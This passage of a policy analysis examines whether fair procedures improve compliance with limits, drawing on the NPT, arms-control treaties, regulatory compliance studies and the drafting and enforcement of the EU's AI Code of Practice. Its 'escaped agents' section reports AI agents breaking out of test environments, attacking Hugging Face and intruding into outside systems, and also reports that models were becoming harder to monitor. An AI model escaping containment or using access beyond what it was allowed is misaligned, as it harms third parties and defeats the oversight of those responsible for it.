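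In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the NPT's effect from selection. They used each country's measurable characteristics to estimate its likelihood of ratifying the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent a year outside the NPT and 1.14 per cent inside it. If those chances stayed constant, about half of the non-members would pursue weapons within ten years, compared with 11 per cent of the members.

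Fuhrmann and Lupu could not measure every reason a government might want nuclear weapons, and secret programmes make the dates in their data uncertain. Their tests suggest that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result. CSIS calls the result strong evidence if such factors are limited, but doubts that anyone can fully isolate the treaty's effect. The estimate covers everything that comes with membership, including inspections and the threat of sanctions. It suggests that an unequal treaty can restrain its members, but leaves open whether the inequality does harm.

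### Whether slow disarmament weakens compliance

Many diplomats and scholars argue that non-nuclear states will stop complying with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) if the five nuclear states don't disarm. *Is the NPT unraveling?* describes a widespread view in the 1960s that other countries were unlikely to give up nuclear weapons indefinitely while a few kept them. Nina Tannenwald and Harald Müller have both argued that slow disarmament and double standards make the treaty seem unjust and so weaken support for it.

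Jeffrey Knopf examined this argument in 2012 and thought the link between disarmament and non-proliferation was real but probably modest. Governments decide whether to seek nuclear weapons mainly because of their own security and politics. Disarmament could even encourage proliferation if American allies came to doubt that the United States would protect them. Others question whether the treaty contains such a bargain. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*, the American and Soviet drafters insisted that the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states should not depend on each other, and rejected proposals to require particular steps towards disarmament.

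The history also fits the argument poorly. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 it had 12,241, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figure cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). North Korea, Libya and Iran pursued secret nuclear work while the total was falling fastest.

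The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record after 1995 is a closer test. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so its members had to decide that year whether to extend it. Albin has used these talks to study how fairness affects negotiations. Many non-nuclear states wanted a limited extension so they could keep pressing the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm. They accepted a permanent one alongside promises of a nuclear test ban, further disarmament and work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban has never taken legal effect and the Middle East zone doesn't exist, yet only North Korea has left the treaty.

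Governments that feel cheated by a treaty may instead refuse to accept further obligations. Brazil has declined stricter IAEA inspections, citing the lack of disarmament, and Egypt has linked its own refusal to Israel's absence from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Unfairness may therefore have hindered efforts to strengthen the NPT more than it has reduced compliance with existing duties.

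### After the strikes on Iran

The NPT's periodic review conference failed in May 2026 for the third time in a row. Its president, Do Hung Viet, had warned that the treaty might lose its credibility if the conference failed again. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

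Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue. This is evidence against blaming slow disarmament for the failures. But the 2015 dispute was about the Middle East zone, which was part of the 1995 bargain.

Iran is now the treaty's hardest case. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and a wider war began in February 2026. Before the first strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, and that the agency can't rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. Inspectors still had no access to the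 bombed sites in mid-November, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

Bills to leave the NPT are before Iran's parliament. A senior member said parliament would pass one quickly if the leadership decided to withdraw, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. Khatiri (2026), in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, reports that a hardline faction called for withdrawal in October. The faction objected that the treaty allows some countries but not others to have nuclear weapons, and also argued that the recent wars proved Iran needed them. A government that wants a bomb for its own safety could complain about unfairness whether or not that was its real motive. Still, other non-nuclear members have seen two nuclear-armed states attack a treaty member, which could make their own obligations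 seem less fair.

A member can leave the NPT with three months' notice (Zee News, *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*), whereas Japan had to give two years' notice to leave the Washington Naval Treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months for an AI treaty, roughly the time the fastest builders have taken to complete a very large data centre. Finke wants the remaining members to have time to stay ahead of a rival that starts building. A longer period would give them more warning, but a government that feared falling behind might cheat rather than wait.

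### American chip controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The controls bind sellers, and China never agreed to them, so it breaks no promise when its companies get around them.

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of such chips.

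China is also replacing American chips with its own. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. In January 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware.

The controls may still have slowed China. Finke cites an estimate that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, though a shortage of chips is only one possible reason. The response to the controls is also weak evidence about whether fairness affects compliance, because smugglers want profit and China was trying to make its own advanced chips long before 2022. The controls probably made that effort more urgent and will matter less as it succeeds.

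### Ten limits compared

| Limit | Consent | Equal duties | Verification | Enforcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons ban | Free | Yes | None | Security Council, where Russia has a veto | Vast secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons ban | Free, except Syria | Yes | Inspections | Sanctions and some air strikes on Syria | Declared stockpiles destroyed; Syria cheated and Russia is accused of it |
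| Landmine ban | Free | Yes | Members' own reports | Very little | Five members left; Ukraine broke the ban |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Free | Yes | Satellites | American pressure | Soviet radar dismantled; United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | Free | Yes | Inspections until 2001, then satellites | Slow American response | Missiles destroyed; Russia later cheated; United States left in 2019 |
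| Washington Naval Treaty | Free | No | None | Threat of a new arms race | Battleship limits mostly kept until Japan left |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Mostly free | No | Inspections of non-nuclear members | Sanctions, sometimes force | Six members in breach; one left |
| Versailles limits on Germany | Imposed | No | Inspections until 1927 | Occupation until 1930 | Secret evasion, then open breach in 1935 |
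| Resolution 687 on Iraq | Imposed | No | Intrusive inspections, with a four-year gap | Sanctions and bombing | Largely disarmed |
| American chip controls | None | No | Checks on buyers | Prosecution of smugglers | Smuggling and Chinese substitutes |

In these cases, compliance was generally better when limits were backed by intrusive inspections and a credible threat, at least while both lasted. Equality alone doesn't predict compliance. The Soviet Union secretly broke an equal ban from the start, while nearly all members of the unequal NPT seem to have complied. Consent isn't a good predictor either, because Iraq disarmed under terms it hated.

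The table can't show how much each factor matters. Even if every column before the outcome had only two possible values, there would be 16 combinations and only ten cases. The countries also differ greatly in power, and these cases are famous partly because some failed badly. The consent column is a crude measure of procedural fairness, since a government may sign freely without anyone having listened to it.

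A limit on AI training could apply equally to all countries but be dictated by a few chip-producing governments. None of the ten arms limits, taken as a whole, was both equal and imposed in this way. The closest precedent is Syria, which was threatened into joining the ban on chemical weapons, a ban that applies equally to all its members. Syria gave up everything it had declared but went on using chemical weapons.

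## Whether companies comply more with regulators they think fair

A government that accepts a limit on AI training still has to make companies comply with it, because private companies build most of the largest systems. Premise 3 is that fairness affects companies as well as individuals. Researchers have tested this mostly on small businesses, and mostly by asking how fairly inspectors treat them. Proposals for AI usually promise a say in writing the rules instead.

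### Who in a company could respond

Suppose a developer could release its next model two months before a rival if it exceeded a training limit by 5 per cent. Its executives would decide whether to do so. They might have negotiated the limit in person, but they answer to investors who were not there. Compliance staff deal with the regulator most often and would be the first to notice fair treatment, but they can rarely stop a profitable project. Engineers would know the run was too large and could report it or refuse to work on it, but most of them would never have met anyone from the regulator.

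Direct contact with the regulator may matter a great deal. In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues asked professionals about hypothetical business situations whose details varied. Fairness and legitimacy mattered only where managers had direct contact with the regulator.

Resentment can also affect a business in ways an inspector might miss. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, quote the head of an American nursing home association as saying that owners who think a fine is unfair will take the money from food or medical supplies instead of profits. An AI developer that resented a fine might similarly cut its safety staff and leave its computing budget alone.

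### Inspections of Australian nursing homes

Makkai and Braithwaite used inspection results to measure compliance, which few studies of fairness do. In 1987 the Australian government began to take over nursing home inspections from the states and introduced 31 standards on matters such as health care, privacy and fire safety. Teams of at least two inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours at each home, rated it on every standard and discussed the ratings with its staff. Most homes had a second inspection 18 to 20 months later.

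The researchers asked each home's director of nursing whether the inspectors were consistent and unbiased, respected the director's rights, corrected mistakes and listened. They then compared the answers from 192 homes with the change in the number of standards each home met.

Overall fairness made no clear difference. Each extra point on a ten-point scale was associated with meeting only 0.15 more standards, which could easily have been chance. When Makkai and Braithwaite tested each element of fairness separately, only control predicted improvement. Homes improved more when their directors felt they had been able to put their case and influence the ratings. This fits Thibaut and Walker's original theory, though inspectors might also have given higher marks to directors who argued with them. Makkai and Braithwaite think this second explanation less likely, because independent inspectors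 who rated the same homes agreed closely.

Fairness had a correlation of 0.54 with whether directors liked the inspection system, much stronger than its correlation with compliance. A study that had only asked for opinions would therefore have greatly overstated the effect of fair treatment.

Fear of punishment did not predict improvement either. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai's earlier analysis of 410 nursing homes, found partial support for the idea that managers comply when they expect inspectors to detect a breach, but no support for the idea that more likely or heavier penalties increase compliance.

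Praise had the clearest effect. Homes whose inspectors used one standard deviation more praise than average met about 1.5 more standards at the second inspection. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite 1994) also linked inspectors' trust in a home to better compliance. But inspectors were more distrustful of homes at risk of providing poor care, so good care may have produced some of the trust.

### Fishermen, farmers and taxpayers

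Much of the other research relies on what people say about their own behaviour. Fishing is a useful case for premise 4 because patrols see so little of it. Kuperan and Sutinen report in *Blue Water Crime* that the chance of being caught breaking a fishing rule is typically below 1 per cent, yet 50 to 90 per cent of fishermen normally comply. Many fishermen explain their compliance as a need to do the right thing.

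Their own study suggests that fairness matters less. They interviewed 318 trawler fishermen in Malaysia about a ban on trawling near the coast, and about three-quarters admitted breaking it. In three of the four states they surveyed, an hour of trawling inside the banned zone brought in more than two and a half times as much as an hour outside it. Fishermen were more likely to break the ban if they had more to gain or thought many others were breaking it.

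Most measures of fair procedure did not predict who broke the fishing ban. Fishermen who said the government was right to impose it were more likely to break it, perhaps because a ban that keeps honest fishermen out leaves more fish for those who ignore it. But those who felt that officials had considered fishermen's views when writing the rules fished illegally on fewer days. Fewer days of illegal fishing help a fish stock even if nobody stops completely, but partial compliance with an AI limit might achieve little.

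*Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Winter and May, 2001) found that a sense of duty and the opinions of others influenced Danish farmers' compliance as much as calculations of cost and punishment did. Knowing the rules was also critical. But polite inspectors may matter less than this suggests, because *Regulatory enforcement and compliance* (May and Winter, 1999) found that the enforcement choices of municipal agencies did more to bring about compliance than the styles of individual inspectors.

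The criminologist Kristina Murphy surveyed Australians whom the tax office had ordered to repay deductions claimed through avoidance schemes. Many refused for years, and she attributed this partly to their feeling that the office had treated them unfairly. They also owed the office a lot of money, which gave them another reason to call it unfair.

### A say in writing the rule

A company may have no complaint about its inspectors and still think that it should have had a say in the rule they enforce. The best evidence on whether a say improves compliance comes from a randomised trial in Vietnam, which Malesky and Taussig, in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, ran with a business chamber close to the government. The labour ministry had drafted a regulation to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals. From October 2014 the chamber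 visited 1,200 firms, which the researchers had randomly divided into three groups:

- 517 firms watched a video about the draft's 11 main clauses, and the chamber asked for their comments on each clause.
- 295 firms received the same information, but the chamber did not ask for comments.
- 388 firms, the control group, watched a video about the chamber's other work.

About 13 months later, chemical safety experts who did not know what the study was testing offered the firms a free audit. Firms in the first group were 8 to 10 per cent more likely than the others to let the auditors onto the factory floor. If refusals count as non-compliance, the first group complied with an average of 42 per cent of the relevant clauses, compared with 36 per cent in the control group. J-PAL's *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, a summary by a research centre that supports such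 trials, notes that information without a chance to comment did not improve compliance.

Only 28 per cent of the firms in the first group said anything specific enough for the drafters to use. The effect on compliance was larger when Malesky and Taussig left these firms out, so it probably did not come from winning concessions, and the invitation itself seems to have mattered. This directly supports premises 1 and 2 among firms, with evidence from random assignment and outside auditors instead of opinions.

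The result for compliance is less certain than the result for access. It holds only if firms that turned the auditors away were at most half as likely to comply as firms that let them in. If many of the firms that refused had safe factories and just disliked visitors, the invitation may have made firms more open without making them much safer. The audits also carried no penalties, and even the firms that had a say broke more than half of the clauses.

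Most of these firms were small and had few political connections. In a 2016 survey of Vietnamese private firms, 61 per cent said the state favoured large, elite companies, so an invitation to comment may have been a pleasant surprise. The heads of the leading AI companies already meet presidents and ministers, so they may take consultation for granted, and would probably notice if nobody acted on what they said. The Vietnamese rule also required things like handrails and separate storage for chemicals that react with each other, which cost far less than giving up a lead in AI.

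### Fair or merely lenient

The revised Vietnamese draft reduced the distance that welders had to keep from chemical stores from 20 metres to 15. Few of the draft's changes came from firms' comments, but critics of consultation worry about concessions like this because they fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the businesses it oversees. A company may call a captured regulator fair because it requires little and overlooks breaches. The company's inspection records would look good too, so perceived fairness and recorded compliance could rise together without making anyone safer.

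Companies can also complain of unfairness as a tactic. Allan Fels, who chaired Australia's competition regulator from 1995 to 2003, publicised its cases against businesses in the media. Large companies and their lawyers called this unfair trial by media and warned that it would make businesses less cooperative. Fels replied that big business disliked the publicity because it hindered efforts to soften the law.

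*The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011) examined both sides' claims with a survey of 999 of Australia's largest businesses, conducted shortly after Fels retired. Senior staff rated the regulator and described their company's attitude to competition law and the practical steps its managers took to comply. Parker and Nielsen sorted 898 of the businesses into three groups by their opinions of the regulator.

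| View of the regulator | Share of businesses | Steps taken to comply | Attitude to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening, and not very fair or flexible | 46% | (comparison group) | (comparison group) |
| Fair and accommodating, but not threatening | 35% | Fewer | No better |
| Both strong and fair | 19% | About the same | Better |

The second group gives the capture objection some support, because these businesses thought well of the regulator and did less to comply. The third group suggests that fairness improves attitudes when combined with a credible threat. These businesses felt more obliged to obey the law and were less inclined to fight the regulator, but they did no more in practice to comply than businesses that only felt threatened.

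When Parker and Nielsen considered each opinion separately, businesses that thought enforcement was likely and severe took clearly more steps to comply. Whether they thought the regulator was just made almost no difference. One person in each company reported all of this at a single time, so businesses with good compliance departments may have expected more enforcement simply because they knew more about the regulator's powers.

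The idea that a regulator should be both strong and fair comes from responsive regulation, a theory Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in 1992. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if the company will not cooperate, and keeps its harshest penalties, such as withdrawing a licence, for the worst cases. A company that starts to cooperate can expect milder treatment, but it has to earn that leniency, which is the theory's answer to the capture objection.

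Evidence that this works is limited. Nielsen and Parker (2009) observe in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* that researchers have rarely tested the theory as a whole. Some encouraging evidence comes from the Australian nursing homes, where compliance improved most under inspectors who made their disapproval clear but let managers regain their good standing. Compliance fell under inspectors who stigmatised managers, and tolerant, understanding inspectors had results in between. But in Parker and Nielsen's survey, fewer than one business in five saw the competition regulator as both strong and fair, so this reputation may be hard to earn.

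Making the threat of escalation credible would be harder still in AI, because a government that relies on a developer for its defence or economic growth may never dare to shut it down, and the developer would know this. Escalation also takes time, so it works better for late reports and poor record-keeping than for a single dangerous training run, which the regulator would need to be able to stop at once.

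A penalty may be more credible if it ends once the problem is fixed. Makkai and Braithwaite quote a New Jersey inspector who said that nursing homes rarely appeal against a ban on new admissions because the state lifts it as soon as they fix the problem. An AI regulator could similarly stop a developer from starting new training runs until the developer lets inspectors in.

### A few companies in a race

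The modest average effects found among hundreds of small firms could still matter for a handful of AI developers if an agreement needs all of them to comply. If eight developers each independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping to a limit, the chance that all eight complied would be 43 per cent. If a say in the rule raised each developer's chance by six percentage points, about the difference found in Vietnam, that chance would rise to 72 per cent. But if each developer started at 36 per cent, like the Vietnamese control group, the same gain would leave almost no chance that all eight complied.

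In a race, each developer's decision whether to comply would affect the others'. The Malaysian fishermen broke the ban more when they thought others were breaking it. An AI developer has more reason to react this way, because a rival that cheats could take its customers and its lead. A fair hearing would do little to reassure a developer that its rivals are complying, but inspections that visibly apply to everyone might.

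A company's size could either help or hinder compliance. In Parker and Nielsen's survey, businesses with more resources did more to comply and felt a stronger duty to obey the law, but were also more inclined to resist the regulator, perhaps because they employed more lawyers. There are so few developers that a regulator's senior staff could know every chief executive personally. Rorie and colleagues' evidence suggests that fairness matters most in such direct contact. This contact would also give the companies more opportunities to capture the regulator, especially if its staff hoped to work for them later.

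## How the EU's AI Code of Practice was drafted and who signed it

Independent experts drafted the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI from September 2024 to July 2025, in an open process that included the companies that build the largest AI models. The code covers the models behind products such as ChatGPT. Most of the leading Western developers signed it, but their signatures don't show that they thought the process was fair, because the law gave them practical reasons to sign and some of them had strongly criticized the drafts.

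### The law behind the Code

The AI Act binds every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Article 53 requires these companies to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model has "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires the company to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has systemic risk.

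These articles are short and don't specify which tests an engineer should run. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, to help providers and others draw up codes of practice with the details. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as an interim measure for the period after the duties begin. Formal technical standards should eventually replace it.

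If the drafters had not produced an adequate code by August 2025, the Commission could have written common rules itself. Companies negotiated knowing that they might otherwise face rules they had not helped write.

### How the drafters worked

The AI Office invited anyone with relevant expertise to apply, and nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting online on 30 September 2024. The office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former Dutch MEP Marietje Schaake. They ran four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and how companies should govern them.

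| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening meeting |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code, ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May |

After each draft, participants could send written comments and discuss the text in online meetings. They had only two weeks to comment on the first draft. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the experts received input from over 1,000 stakeholders in total, including model providers, small businesses, academics, rights holders and campaign groups.

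Model providers also met the chairs in separate workshops. The AI Office justified this by saying that the Code was mainly addressed to providers, and it promised to share the minutes with the other participants.

By the usual elements of procedural fairness, the process did well on neutrality, because the drafters did not work for the companies the code would bind. Participants had plenty of opportunity to give their views, though that opportunity was unequal. Explaining decisions was the hardest element, because the 13 drafters had other jobs and could not answer a thousand participants individually.

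### What changed between drafts

The chairs made concessions to several groups, but companies probably gained the most.

| Issue | Earlier drafts | Final Code | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A risk that providers had to assess in the second draft, but optional in the third | Not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, though signatories must consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks | Companies wanted a short list; campaigners and MEPs won part of it back |
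| Training data obtained from others | Providers had to check that the supplier had respected copyright | No such duty | Companies |
| Performance indicators | Attached to many measures in the second draft | Mostly gone | Companies |
| Testing by outside evaluators | Required in some cases | Required, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and where no qualified evaluator can be found | Safety researchers wanted to keep it; industry groups said that the Act did not require it |

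Every signatory to the safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories may continue to develop a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves, in a safety framework that they give to the AI Office. The Code requires substantial paperwork, testing and security, but it contains nothing like a fixed cap on computation. It is therefore weak evidence of how companies would respond to a limit that stopped them from building something.

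### Complaints from every side

In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued that holding separate workshops for model providers had given them a structural advantage. Other participants mostly had to submit questions in large online meetings and vote for the ones they wanted the chairs to answer. Reporters Without Borders had already left the drafting process because it thought that the drafts neglected the risks AI poses to reliable information and that industry had too much influence.

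In March, MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act objected that the third draft made it voluntary to assess some risks to democracy and fundamental rights, which they said the law did not allow. Organisations of authors, publishers and musicians said that having no code at all would be better than having the third draft, and they were still dissatisfied with the final version.

Companies complained that the Code was too strict. In February 2025 Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called it a step in the wrong direction, and his counterpart at Meta, Joel Kaplan, said its requirements were unworkable. The American government also lobbied against it. A week before the Code was published, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the main duties of the AI Act for two years.

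The Commission refused to delay the duties on general-purpose models. It answered complaints about access by pointing out that the chairs were independent and that every participant could comment on each draft. When the Code came out, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. She meant this as a reason for companies to sign, but a critic could have quoted it as evidence of regulatory capture.

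Campaigners objected to both the procedure and the text, while companies objected almost entirely to the text. Complaints from opposite sides don't prove that the process was neutral, because each side has reason to complain whatever happens. Google and Meta had more access to the chairs than nearly anyone else, but neither seems to have become less critical of the drafts as a result. That is a problem for premise 1, that fair procedures make a rule seem legitimate.

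### The signatures

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code.

| Developer | Response |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Signed all three chapters |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Meta | Refused |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and other major Chinese developers | Not on the Commission's list |

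Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published, that it would not sign (UGGC Avocats, *AI Act*, 2025). Kaplan said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the Act.

The Commission lists signatories on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In April 2026 the page listed 28 companies that had signed the whole Code. By the start of August it listed 21, and the number was the same in September. Eight companies were no longer listed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One company, AI Studio Delta, had joined.

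The Commission has not explained on the page why the eight companies are no longer listed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) allows a company to withdraw its signature at any time, so some of the eight may have left. Alternatively, the Commission may have removed small firms before it began to enforce the law on 2 August 2026, because only current or potential providers of general-purpose models may sign. None of the eight is a leading developer, so the share of advanced AI development covered by the Code hardly changed, even though the number of signatories fell by a quarter.

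### What a signature is worth to a company

Signing the Code makes compliance easier to prove. In July 2025, the European Commission told companies that it would focus its enforcement on whether signatories kept to the Code, and promised signatories more predictability and less administrative work (*AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way, for example by comparing their own measures with those in the Code. The Commission also warned that these companies might receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

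Signatories got some leniency too. The AI Office said it would not necessarily treat a company that had only partly implemented the Code as having broken its commitments, and would assume good faith. It planned to work closely with providers in the first year, "in particular those who adhere" to the Code, as EUbusiness reported. Under Article 101, the Commission must take into account commitments made in a code when it sets a fine.

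The fine can be up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion broke the law and faced the maximum fine of €600 million. If the Commission reduced the fine by a tenth because the company had signed the code, the company would save €60 million. That would be a reason to sign whatever the company thought of Bengio's chairmanship.

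Signing also adds little burden, because the legal duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply anyway. A company that refuses to sign avoids only the Code's detailed measures. Signatories keep some influence over how the rules work. They have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure everyone applies the Code in the same way, and the AI Office will review the text at least every two years.

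Google and Mistral both signed despite reservations, which suggests that neither had to think the rules legitimate to find signing worthwhile. Google signed on the same terms as everyone else. Walker said the final text was better than the early drafts, but repeated his worry that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. Mistral signed weeks after asking for the duties to be suspended.

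xAI's choice is the most informative. If it had cared only about lighter scrutiny, it would probably have signed all three chapters. If it had cared mainly about the fairness of the drafting, it would have had little reason to treat the chapters so differently, because all three came out of the same process. Instead it accepted the chapter on safety and called the copyright rules an overreach. What the rules required seems to have mattered more than who had written them or how.

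A better test would have been to ask each company's staff how fairly the chairs were treating them while the text was still being drafted and no one knew which side would win the main arguments. Researchers could then have compared the answers with how the companies later behaved where signing brings no reward and the AI Office sees little, such as how thoroughly they test models that only their own employees use. Outside evaluators would have had to check that behavior.

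### Conduct before and after enforcement began

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. This gap is useful for studying compliance, because any company that felt obliged to comply could have done so without being forced.

*EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March 2026 that an AI Office official wanted companies to do more to prepare. Some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including the summary of training data that the law requires. Most of the large Western developers had signed the Code and taken part in the workshops with the chairs, so the companies with the most say were apparently among the least willing to share information.

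This is the opposite of what one would expect if having a voice had been the main influence on their conduct. But it doesn't prove that they felt no obligation. Large developers have more trade secrets and copyright lawsuits to worry about than small ones, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Companies paid more attention as the deadline approached. In *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, Daws (2026) reported that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. The report appeared on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers before the EU authorities, describes the AI Office's approach until then as very cooperative.

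From 2 August the AI Office could demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It soon used its power to demand documents. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Virkkunen announced the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

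One set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the Commission did not at first name any of the recipients or their countries. In October Virkkunen said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

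Without a full list, outsiders can't tell, even roughly, whether companies that signed the Code were more likely than non-signatories to have published their summaries. A spokesman for the Commission declined to describe the answers the Commission had received. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, he did say that the rules had made companies hand over information. If he is right, this supports the finding from Australian competition law that companies do more to comply when they expect enforcement.

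Published safety frameworks are poor evidence of the Code's influence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the drafting began, and Meta published one in February 2025 but refused to sign the Code. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish frameworks whether or not they have signed it.

### The escaped agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies had signed the code's safety chapter, which requires them to assess the risk of losing control of a model and to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

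The incidents are weak evidence about whether signatories keep their word. Nobody has shown that either company decided to break the Code, and a company that intends to comply can still have an insecure test environment. The incidents also weren't limited to signatories. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Virkkunen also cited incidents at Google DeepMind, which belongs to a signatory, at Meta, which refused to sign, and at independent evaluators.

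The companies' later dealings with the regulator are better evidence. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent questions and was assessing the replies.

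The dispute has exposed a disagreement about what the companies committed to. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts had doubted since September how far the Commission's powers extend over such incidents. Lawyers were still contesting the Act's reach a month later, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some of them argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. Four MEPs, including one of the Act's lead negotiators, also think it doesn't apply to research and testing, which they consider a dangerous gap. The Commission replies that it can act if a model under test escapes and affects the EU market.

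The Commission's reading is sensible as safety policy, since a model can do damage before anyone sells it. But a company that had signed the Code might feel that the Commission had then changed the terms unfairly. OpenAI or Anthropic could respond by withdrawing, but they would lose the benefits of signing and still have to comply with the Act, so withdrawal would probably reflect real resentment. Staying would be much weaker evidence of a company's attitude, because it is in the company's interest anyway.

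Some critics worry that the AI Office, which has about 125 staff for all its work, will be too weak. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check. They also ask for full enforcement of the Code, including fines and removal from the market.

### Pledges made with less consultation

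If consultation improves compliance, companies should comply with the Code better than with pledges that they or a government drafted quickly. The best-studied example of such a pledge is a set of eight commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, after a few weeks of private talks. Nine more companies joined later. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangers before release, share information about risks and protect model weights (the numbers needed to run a model) from theft.

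In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

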